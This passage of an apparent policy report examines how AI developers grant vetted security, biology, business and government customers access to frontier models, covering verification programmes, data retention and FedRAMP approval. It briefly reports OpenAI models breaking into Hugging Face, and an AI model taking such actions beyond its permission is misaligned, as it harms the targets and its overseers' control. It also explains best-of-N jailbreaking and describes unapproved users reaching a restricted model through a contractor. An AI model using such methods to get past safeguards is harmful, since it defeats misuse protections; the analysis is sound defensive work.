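OpenAI published an example of how they differ. A defender asks the model for a small working attack to test a patch for a publicly known flaw, then asks it to run the attack against a live system.

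| Level | Request to write the attack | Request to run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | A filter stops the conversation, or the model refuses and offers safer help, such as a check for vulnerable versions | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | The model writes the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on | The model refuses and offers to help check systems the user owns |
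| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | The model prepares the test and demonstrates it on a vulnerable test service |

An attacker could type the same two requests. The requests don't show who owns the target, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the account and on the user's promise to test only systems they have permission to attack. At the middle level, the model can help prove that a flaw is real, but the user has to take the riskier step without its help.

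OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. It recommended that most defenders use GPT-5.5 with trusted access instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused a lot of what its users asked for, and when OpenAI later tested it on advanced requests, it completed only 57.3% of them.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model but keeps the model's trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

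Removing the filters made almost no difference on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI recommends Blue for defensive work such as secure code review, malware analysis and checking patches. A customer whose needs go beyond such work should test the model on its own tasks before relying on it.

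The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. A team that mostly writes reports for its developers might do better with Blue even if it could get Red.

OpenAI's approach also differs from Anthropic's pairing in what a successful jailbreak would expose. Someone who gets past Sol's filters still faces Sol's own refusals and doesn't get GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training. But OpenAI has to train and test another model for a fairly small group of customers.

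OpenAI checks an individual's government ID and other signals, such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a physical security key. Those without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with the ordinary safeguards. Organisations may have to describe their security skills and the work they want to do.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says all Daybreak Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but need separate approval for the newer GPT-6-Cyber. This lets OpenAI release each new model to a smaller group first without vetting everyone again from the beginning.

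### Life-science organisations

Companies have been slower to give access to their strongest biology tools than to their security tools. A security team can often show that it owns the system it wants to test, but a biologist has no equivalent proof, because the same laboratory method might help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, on April 16, 2026. At first it accepted only qualified business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. On September 11, OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

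OpenAI requires applicants to do research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and has fewer approved customers. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, presumably because it has checked those customers less thoroughly.

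A company applies through an employee with authority to represent it. OpenAI reviews the company and its planned research, and then an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access. Administrators still have to give each approved user access to the model. A laboratory at an American university can apply through a separate academic plan, usually led by its principal investigator. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

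The first GPT-Rosalind, which had specialised training, beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research, most clearly in designing materials for cloning DNA. A laboratory that only needs help with papers and data may gain little from going through the approval process.

OpenAI has another programme for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a customer to appoint someone to watch for misuse by its staff, and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Except for some government bodies, customers must also cover claims that others bring against OpenAI over use that breaks the terms. A serious claim could cost a small laboratory far more than the access is worth.

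Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by August. Anthropic explained that researchers outside the programme had to use Opus models because Fable blocked professional work in biology and drug development. The programme was still invitation-only in early September, but researchers could apply by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

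Access can depend on an organisation's nationality as well as its research. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. Three months earlier, an export order had forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add other organisations in the US and abroad.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google began with a small pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on July 21 and reserved for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria at that point.

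Google launched a larger scheme, the Fairwind Program, on September 2. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says the program had more than 650 partners worldwide. Partners got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and could use it with CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, then writes and checks patches. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others rely on.

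Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line of models, so a shortage of computing capacity explains this restriction less convincingly than it did for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as very expensive to run. Google says it restricted the model because attackers could misuse it too.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the conditions for early access. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may give the model only to its internal security teams, must keep track of which employees use it, and can't share or resell access. Permitted work includes malware analysis and authorised attack simulations.

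Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google directs those that aren't customers to its instructions for getting started, so a defender may have to become a customer before it can apply. Any Cloud customer can already use CodeMender with Google's public models.

### Published criteria and private judgement

All three companies publish enough for an organisation to decide whether to apply. They publish much less about how they decide.

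| Programme | What applicants can find out | What the company decides privately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Levels, accepted evidence, security conditions, user limits and target times | How much weight to give an applicant's legal environment and customers |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Information OpenAI may ask for and account rules | How to combine identity, risk and intended use into a decision |
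| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Three principles, eligible types of customer and the steps of an application | What counts as a clear public benefit or adequate oversight |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Priority groups, permitted work and security conditions | Which applicants are important enough and what a bad record is |

Anthropic publishes the most detailed criteria, but tells applicants that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. Its October guidance gives other grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone passes on the model's abilities or that a government forces an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police.

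These concerns are reasonable, but while a firm can train its staff or buy better security, it can't change the laws of the country where it operates. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence, but this won't help if they were rejected because of their location.

One security argument for keeping some of the vetting process private is that someone with a complete checklist could build a convincing fake company around it. Human judgement can also help honest applicants whose work doesn't fit a standard category. But this discretion gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry, which is why Axios called them "kingmakers". A developer may also sell its own security products. Claude Security, for example, competes for some of the work that outside firms do.

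Developers could explain their decisions more fully without publishing their fraud checks. They could give each rejected applicant the general reason, and publish how many applications they approve by country and type of organisation. Outsiders could then see whether developers reject small or foreign defenders more often.

### When the wrong people get in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of unapproved users in a private online forum had been regularly using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most carefully restricted model, since the company announced it on April 7. The account came from a person familiar with the matter, and Bloomberg also saw documents.

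One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, which helped the group get in. According to Fortune (2026), the group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems.

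Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the group bypassed the vetting through a supplier's system. Anyone planning a limited preview should include contractors and suppliers in the security checks and avoid model addresses that an outsider can guess. The news report came two weeks after the first use, which raises doubts about monitoring, though Anthropic may have noticed earlier and said nothing.

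Later conditions, such as short-lived keys and limits on the number of users, make this kind of access harder to get or share, but they can't remove the risk as programmes grow. If 200 organisations each filled the 75 places allowed under Red Team Access, 15,000 people would have access. If one in 10,000 of them shared it improperly each year, Anthropic should expect one or two leaks a year. The real rate is unknown, but a programme of this size needs monitoring that can catch misuse by people who passed every check.

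### When defenders can't get help

Safeguards also block people they are supposed to protect. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose defensive work Claude blocked. The researcher applied for verification and was approved within three hours. The newsletter describes the block as correct because the system could not yet identify the user.

That was quick, but it is only one case. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with public work linked to an organisation, such as published research or conference talks. A capable defender whose employer keeps their work confidential would have had less public work to point to.

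Biologists had a harder time because they had fewer places to apply. Fable 5's rerouting of requests drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic later cut false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%, which helped students and patients more than professional researchers. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for people doing beneficial research.

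Anthropic warns approved customers that its filters may still block permitted work. Some blocks occur because an administrator hasn't yet switched on access, which most products require after approval. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud have to wait about five more business days.

A delay of that length matters most during an attack, such as the one in July when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's security team. Even a two-day review would be too slow then, and an organisation that needs Red Team Access could wait more than two weeks. Security teams should therefore apply, switch on access and try the model on old incident data before they need it. Developers could help by approving hospitals, utilities and other likely targets before a new model launches, and by keeping staff on call for urgent applications.

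## Release to businesses

Most companies never apply to a vetted programme and instead get a new model through the developer's API, in a workspace their own administrators run, or from a cloud provider they already pay. In the main launches since June 2026, they got access at most about two weeks after the first outside users. A bank or hospital often takes longer than that to start using the model after launch, because its lawyers, security staff and administrators begin preparing on launch day.

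### Who gets the model first

A few companies test a model privately before its launch. Cognition, for example, had GPT-6 Astra early enough to build it into Devin by launch day, and it gave OpenAI a testimonial. The public sees little of this testing apart from such testimonials. Because the developer selects them, they are weak evidence of how the model will perform for anyone else.

Google also has a more open scheme for unfinished features in Workspace, its office software. In July it renamed the scheme from Gemini Alpha to Gemini Beta and left control with each customer's administrators (Google, 2026). Even the cheapest business plan includes the scheme, so a small firm can test features early without a personal invitation.

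The next group is usually approved organisations, most of them in security. For example, thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon when the company opened it to members of its Fairwind Program on September 30, according to Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google said it was still strengthening the safeguards and was taking part in the US government's voluntary review process. It planned to release the model next to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, but gave no date, as Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026).

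Google released Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on the same day, October 13, according to Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan also got it that day in the Gemini app.

| Model | Approved organisations | Ordinary business customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9 (Mythos) | June 9 (Fable) |
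| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | From September 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | November 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9 (Mythos) | November 9 (Fable) |

Anthropic could serve both groups on the same day because it gave them different versions. Google also makes a version of each model with fewer cyber restrictions, but it still gave defenders earlier access to Argon and Carbon. Ordinary customers on Google's cloud got Gemini 4 Neon first, on November 18, and the version for defenders followed on November 23, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

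Google Cloud lists the defenders' versions as "generally available", although only customers on the Fairwind allowlist can use them. Google uses the phrase to describe how finished and supported a product is, so a buyer who sees it in a sales document should still ask whether the model requires individual approval.

### Buying from a cloud provider

A business may prefer to buy a model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft because it has already checked that company's security and signed a contract with it. These cloud providers resell models from several developers, including their rivals. Google Cloud began offering Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the same day Anthropic added it to its own list of available models. OpenAI's Astra was available on Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock at launch.

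Cloud platforms therefore lag behind developers' own APIs on launch dates less than they used to. The delays are more often in details such as when a model is declared ready for production use. Google Cloud offered xAI's Grok 4.7 as a preview on September 30 and declared it ready for production on October 27. A company that doesn't allow previews in important systems had to wait 27 days to use it there.

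Features can arrive late too, even on the developer's own cloud. Argon can write up to about a million tokens in one answer, but at launch it could do so through only one of Google's two main programming interfaces. Customers using the other, the Interactions API, got the feature on November 5.

Some cloud customers resell the model inside their own products. If one user breaks the rules, the provider may act against the customer's whole account and cut off everyone else. Since November 11, Google has let these companies attach an anonymous ID for each user to their requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person. A software firm can reduce this risk to its other users by setting up the IDs before launch.

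### What administrators control

On OpenAI's Enterprise plan, Astra was off by default at launch. An administrator had to enable it and could then restrict which websites and desktop applications it could use. OpenAI also lets organisations require a person's approval before the model takes a consequential action. Google offers similar confirmation rules for models that operate a computer. These cover steps such as payments and changes to data, and administrators can impose them on the whole organisation.

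Keeping Astra off by default delays employees who could safely use it on the first day, but it gives administrators a chance to set limits on a model that can operate business software directly. A company could start with a small team and no access to payment systems, then add more employees and allow Astra to use those systems.

The plan also limits how much a company can use the model. In the ordinary ChatGPT window, a Business Standard seat includes 15 messages a month with GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra offered there, which is enough to try the model but not to use it every day. A Premium seat includes 50 messages a week. Messages to the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro count against the same allowance.

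### Compliance checks on both sides

The developer checks whether it may serve the customer and on what terms. It may have to confirm the customer's country, its eligibility for special data terms and, for restricted models, its identity. The customer has more to check:

| Check | What the customer needs to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Security audit | Whether an independent auditor has examined the supplier's controls, and whether the audit covers this product |
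| Data-processing terms | What the supplier may do with the data, who else handles it, and how soon the supplier must report a breach |
| Data residency | Where the supplier stores the data and where the model runs |
| Sector rules | Whether the contract meets the rules for health, finance or another regulated field |
| Validation | Whether the model does the customer's own work well enough |

Data residency is easy to misread because a developer can store data in one country and process it in another. GPT-5.6 is available in the United Arab Emirates, for example, but OpenAI doesn't support it for customers who require the model to run there. A bank in Dubai could therefore find the UAE on the list of supported countries and still be unable to use the model under its own rules.

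Google's newest models also reach some regions late. Neon launched with global, US and EU processing options, so a Canadian company that had to keep processing in Canada couldn't use it. Google added Canada and Japan for an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on November 9, but that model was already the default in Google's CodeMender security tool by mid-October.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a supplier that handles patient records for a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement. Signing one with Anthropic doesn't clear every Claude product, because Claude Enterprise, the API and the Cowork agent each have their own eligibility and retention rules, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A hospital that has approved the API for summarising records would have to check the chat app's rules before letting doctors use it.

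Banks have to supervise their suppliers. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for important functions to give a bank the right to audit the supplier and to end the contract. AI developers are harder to supervise because they may change a model or its filters more often than a bank expects to review a supplier.

The developer's test results can't replace the customer's own validation. OpenAI reported that Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. It didn't give the underlying rates, so Astra could have failed in 2.2% of the tasks if Sol failed in 20%, or in 0.22% if Sol failed in 2%. OpenAI also chose unusually hard cases, so a bank couldn't use even the actual rates to predict how often the model would make a mistake with the bank's accounts.

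After launch, a customer needs records to show its auditors. Google Cloud can log the model, region and any error for each request to Gemini or Claude, without recording the prompt or the answer. These logs can help a bank show where the model processed its requests without keeping another copy of confidential text.

### Zero data retention against safety monitoring

Many regulated companies insist on zero data retention because a supplier can't later leak data it doesn't store. In June, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule that removed this option for its most capable models. The rule applies to the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a category separate from the US government's covered frontier models.

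Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

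1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

A system that could review past requests would link 500 attempts, nearly all of which failed, to one persistent attacker, whereas a filter that keeps no record of the requests it examines would treat each attempt separately.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These protections are reasonable, but they aren't enough for a bank whose rules forbid outsiders from reading the material at all.

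The banks also objected to the storage itself. Adding a company that holds client data can mean notifying all those clients and changing their contracts, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains. Anthropic worked on an alternative with more than 100 companies. They included members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks, among them Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo.

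Under the resulting system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can store the monitored data in its own cloud account and encrypt it with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send warnings to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also needs staff to handle the warnings.

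The design works best when the customer is the victim. A bank has a strong reason to act quickly if a thief is using its account to access the model. The design works less well if the person misusing the model also reads the warnings, or if the whole company is a front. Anthropic's eligibility check should keep out many front companies, but it can't do much about a dishonest insider.

Anthropic announced EFS in September and planned to introduce it in phases during the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse. It gives a similar exemption for Mythos 5.2 to eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention.

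CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal after pressure from businesses, which is partly true, but the 30-day rule remains the default, as The Stack predicted in August. A small company that isn't eligible still has to accept the rule or use an older model.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument that checking each interaction and then discarding it was not enough to catch sophisticated misuse. Exempt customers have gone back to roughly that arrangement. Anthropic could reply that it knows who these customers are and that its real-time filters still apply to them. But knowing the customer doesn't stop thieves from using a business's stolen credentials, which Anthropic had also warned about. Anthropic appears to have accepted some extra risk for a few months as a commercial compromise.

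In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. When Astra launched in September, OpenAI offered zero data retention to eligible API customers, subject to approval.

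| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are | Who can have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for at least 30 days | Any commercial Fable customer |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Not stored | Eligible customers, mainly for internal use |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Eligible customers, in phases |
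| OpenAI's zero data retention for Astra | Not stored | Approved API customers, for supported functions |

OpenAI's terms look simpler for a bank, but they still require approval and don't cover every function. A narrow signal may also miss some attacks. It could probably be used to count hundreds of similar jailbreak attempts, but a slow espionage campaign made of harmless-looking requests would be harder to recognise without the text of those requests. Neither company has published results showing which system catches more misuse.

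### A bank between launch day and first use

Take an invented US bank that uses older Claude models through Amazon Bedrock with zero data retention. It wants Fable 5.2, launched on November 9, to help its staff review loan contracts. Before anyone can use it:

1. The bank's lawyers confirm that its contract covers the new model and find that the 30-day rule applies.
2. The bank decides whether to accept the rule, request the temporary exemption or apply for EFS. Staff reviewing contracts are an internal use, so the exemption might fit. A chatbot for the bank's own customers probably wouldn't qualify.
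3. The team that supervises suppliers establishes who would hold the data. On Bedrock, retained data stays with Amazon, which the bank has already approved.
4. Engineers create a separate environment for Fable, so that other work can continue without retention. They set the region, encryption keys and logs.
5. Validators compare Fable with the old model on past contracts. They also record how often its filters pass a request to another model.
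6. If the bank uses EFS, its security team assigns people to read the warnings.
7. An administrator opens access to a small group of loan officers.

If a bank's legal and supplier reviews took six weeks, setup one week and validation five, one after another, approving a model would take 12 weeks, or 84 days. Anthropic added Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to its list on June 9, August 31 and November 9, at intervals of 83 and 70 days. A bank that repeated the whole process for each version would finish approving Fable 5 and 5.1 after their successors had arrived.

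If the bank approved the supplier and the data arrangement once, each new version would need only six weeks of setup and validation. The bank could then use Fable 5 for 41 days and Fable 5.1 for 28 days before the next version came out. The bank could also skip versions, since Anthropic still offered all three in November.

Businesses that take a long time to review a new model can miss a launch discount. Google launched Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and planned to double both prices after November 30, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). A customer whose review took six weeks would get about a week of the lower prices, and one whose review took 12 weeks would get none.

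### When employees still can't use the model

Even after a release, an employee may see only the old model in the app. The administrator may not have switched on the new one, or may have given it to a different team. The software may also be out of date. Astra, for example, needs a recent version of Codex, and OpenAI tells users of its desktop app to check for updates manually even if they have just installed one. Some of Google's Workspace changes take up to 15 days to appear. A company should test access with an ordinary employee's account before it announces a start date, because an administrator may see options that others don't.

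Data settings can cause the same problem. Under the standard rule, a company with zero data retention on Microsoft's Azure has to create a separate subscription to use Anthropic's Covered Models. Even if its contract and budget are in order, its developers won't get those models in the subscription they normally use.

Safeguards can disrupt a task partway through. Google's monitors can stop Argon, and OpenAI's can stop Astra, if the model goes beyond what the user intended. Longer tasks create more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly stopped one step in 1,000, a 20-step task would have about a 2% chance of being interrupted, while a 1,000-step task would have about a 63% chance.

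Businesses can limit the damage from an interrupted task by saving progress after each stage and making it safe to repeat the last one. This matters most when the model is changing real records. If it stops halfway through updating 10,000 customer accounts, someone has to know which ones it has already changed before restarting it.

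## Release to government agencies

US officials were testing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, before the public could use it. Yet agencies that rely on Microsoft's government cloud couldn't get the model until September 9, two months after its general release.

A government agency can be among the first to test a model but among the last to use it, because everyday use requires far more approval. A few experts can test a model on invented problems, but a benefits office would have thousands of employees entering citizens' records into it. The office therefore needs a contract, evidence that the service is secure, and an official willing to accept the remaining risk, none of which the government's pre-release tests provide.

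### From purchase to first use

A US federal agency usually has to:

1. Find a way to buy the model, for instance from the developer, a reseller or a cloud provider.
2. Check that the service has FedRAMP authorisation at the right level.
3. For military work, check that the Defense Department has approved the service for data that sensitive.
4. Give its own approval, called an authorisation to operate.
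5. For an isolated or classified network, wait for the provider to install the model there.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, runs a discount scheme called OneGov. In 2025 it agreed to a price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Brave New Coin's *U.S. agencies get ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar, just as GPT-5 arrives*. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares such offers to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration and warns that they rarely stay free.

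OpenAI's next OneGov agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, charges for usage. Agencies pay half the standard price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). An agency with 10,000 employees who each use $40 worth of the service a month at standard prices would pay $2.4 million a year, while a company would pay $6.6 million for the same use. Under the old deal, the agency paid $1. Usage pricing also gives agencies a reason to keep staff off the most expensive models. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that Anthropic's and Google's OneGov agreements were also due to expire at the end of September.

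The new agreement also covers state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI promises to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue. A county's security team therefore avoids the case-by-case judgement that a private firm faces, but it still has to request Daybreak Red.

GSA added another condition of sale around the end of September, when it issued a standard AI clause for government contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected that a draft might exclude open-source AI and disliked its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

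### FedRAMP and its faster track

FedRAMP reviews a cloud service once so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. The older process relied heavily on written descriptions of a company's security. The faster track, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on measurements called Key Security Indicators and on automated checks. For example, a company might now supply data from its login system instead of a paragraph about its secure logins.

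OpenAI got FedRAMP 20x approval for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, 2026, 13 months after GSA announced the track (OpenAI, 2026). That approval came from a pilot phase. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company certified at the same level under the final rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). In early November, nearly 100 products were still in the process, including some from Anthropic.

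FedRAMP approves the service, not each model that runs on it, so OpenAI was able to give federal customers GPT-5.6 under its existing approval one day after the public release. But an agency can learn little from a FedRAMP certificate about how a model behaves. After OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face in July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that companies with a careless approach to security didn't belong in the federal marketplace, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). ChatGPT still had its FedRAMP certification in November.

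The certificate isn't always strong evidence about the service either. Companies pay the outside assessors who check their security claims, as Dudley points out. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) found that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud product even though FedRAMP's reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". Automated checks could make missing evidence harder to overlook if they measure the right things.

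### Defence levels and classified networks

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own scale of impact levels (IL). A higher number means more sensitive data and stricter requirements.

| Approval | Information it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedRAMP Class B, similar to the old "low" level | Information that would do limited harm if it leaked | Google's Gemini for Government (pilot) |
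| FedRAMP Class C, similar to "moderate" | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | ChatGPT Enterprise (pilot), Perplexity |
| FedRAMP High with IL4 and IL5 | The most sensitive unclassified information | GPT-5.4 on Amazon's GovCloud |
| IL6 | Secret information | Azure Government Secret |
| A separate intelligence standard | Top secret information | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |

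A model can be available in a government cloud before it has the approval an agency needs. Amazon offered GPT-5.4 in GovCloud on June 3 (AWS, 2026), but the model didn't receive FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval until 22 days later, on June 25, according to AI Radar's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

After a developer makes a model available to government, each agency decides whether to use it. OpenAI says that use of its FedRAMP products remains subject to each agency's policies and authorisation decisions. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got GPT-5.6 in late July, a few weeks after OpenAI made it available to federal customers.

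Military platforms can take longer. On February 9, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would bring a custom ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for 3 million military and civilian staff. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that it was still a few weeks away, which would make the wait about five months.

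The most secret networks have no connection to the internet, so the provider has to install each new model inside them. The developer also can't rely on the online monitoring it uses for ordinary customers.

### Models and products for government

Anthropic makes Claude Gov for national security users, and the Pentagon has used it through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Much of the public information about it comes from Anthropic's later lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use. Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

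The usage rules are also looser. As of January 2026, Anthropic's rules allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those bans and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

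A government agency might want a different version of a model from the one sold commercially. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A public health agency presumably has to ask about dangerous diseases in ways that would look suspicious from an anonymous user.

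OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. It has many of the same features as ChatGPT Enterprise and differs from the commercial product mainly in where it runs. The Verge reported that an agency can install it in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which makes security and privacy easier to manage. Agencies can now also use ChatGPT Enterprise under FedRAMP, though OpenAI says that version does not yet match the commercial version's features.

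Amazon and Microsoft also run other developers' models in separate government data centres. In Amazon's GovCloud, all processing stays inside an isolated system, but the developer's conditions can still apply. When Claude Fable 5.1 became available there in September, it was subject to the extra data-retention, safety-review and access rules that Anthropic applies to its most capable models everywhere, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). By contrast, when Amazon put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025, it promised not to share customers' content with the model's developer (AWS News Feed, 2025). Anthropic may have to adapt its newer rules before it can offer models like Fable on top-secret networks.

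### How long agencies wait

| Model | General release | Government product | Available there | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6, all sizes | July 9 | ChatGPT Enterprise under FedRAMP | July 10 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 9 | AWS GovCloud | August 24 | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6, all sizes | July 9 | Azure Government | September 9 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | AWS GovCloud | June 30 | 33 days |
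| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | AWS GovCloud | September 1 | None |

The three dates for GPT-5.6 show that the wait can depend more on the product than on the model. An agency that already had ChatGPT Enterprise only had to wait for OpenAI to switch on the new model in an approved service. One that had built its own software on Amazon's or Microsoft's government cloud had to wait for the provider to bring the model into a separate system. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) doesn't mention Sol, the strongest size, so agencies on GovCloud may have waited even longer for Sol.

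Microsoft announced GPT-5.6 for Azure Government in *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). When Azure Government got the model, GPT-6 Astra had already been rolling out to approved customers on commercial Azure for six days, so agencies using Azure Government were a generation behind on the day they got GPT-5.6.

Fable 5.1 launched in AWS GovCloud on the same day as its general launch, which tbreak dates to September 1. A delay therefore isn't inevitable, at least in an unclassified cloud. But AWS describes its GovCloud customers for Fable 5.1 as regulated industries and doesn't mention agencies. Companies use GovCloud too, so the same-day launch doesn't prove that any agency could use the model that day.

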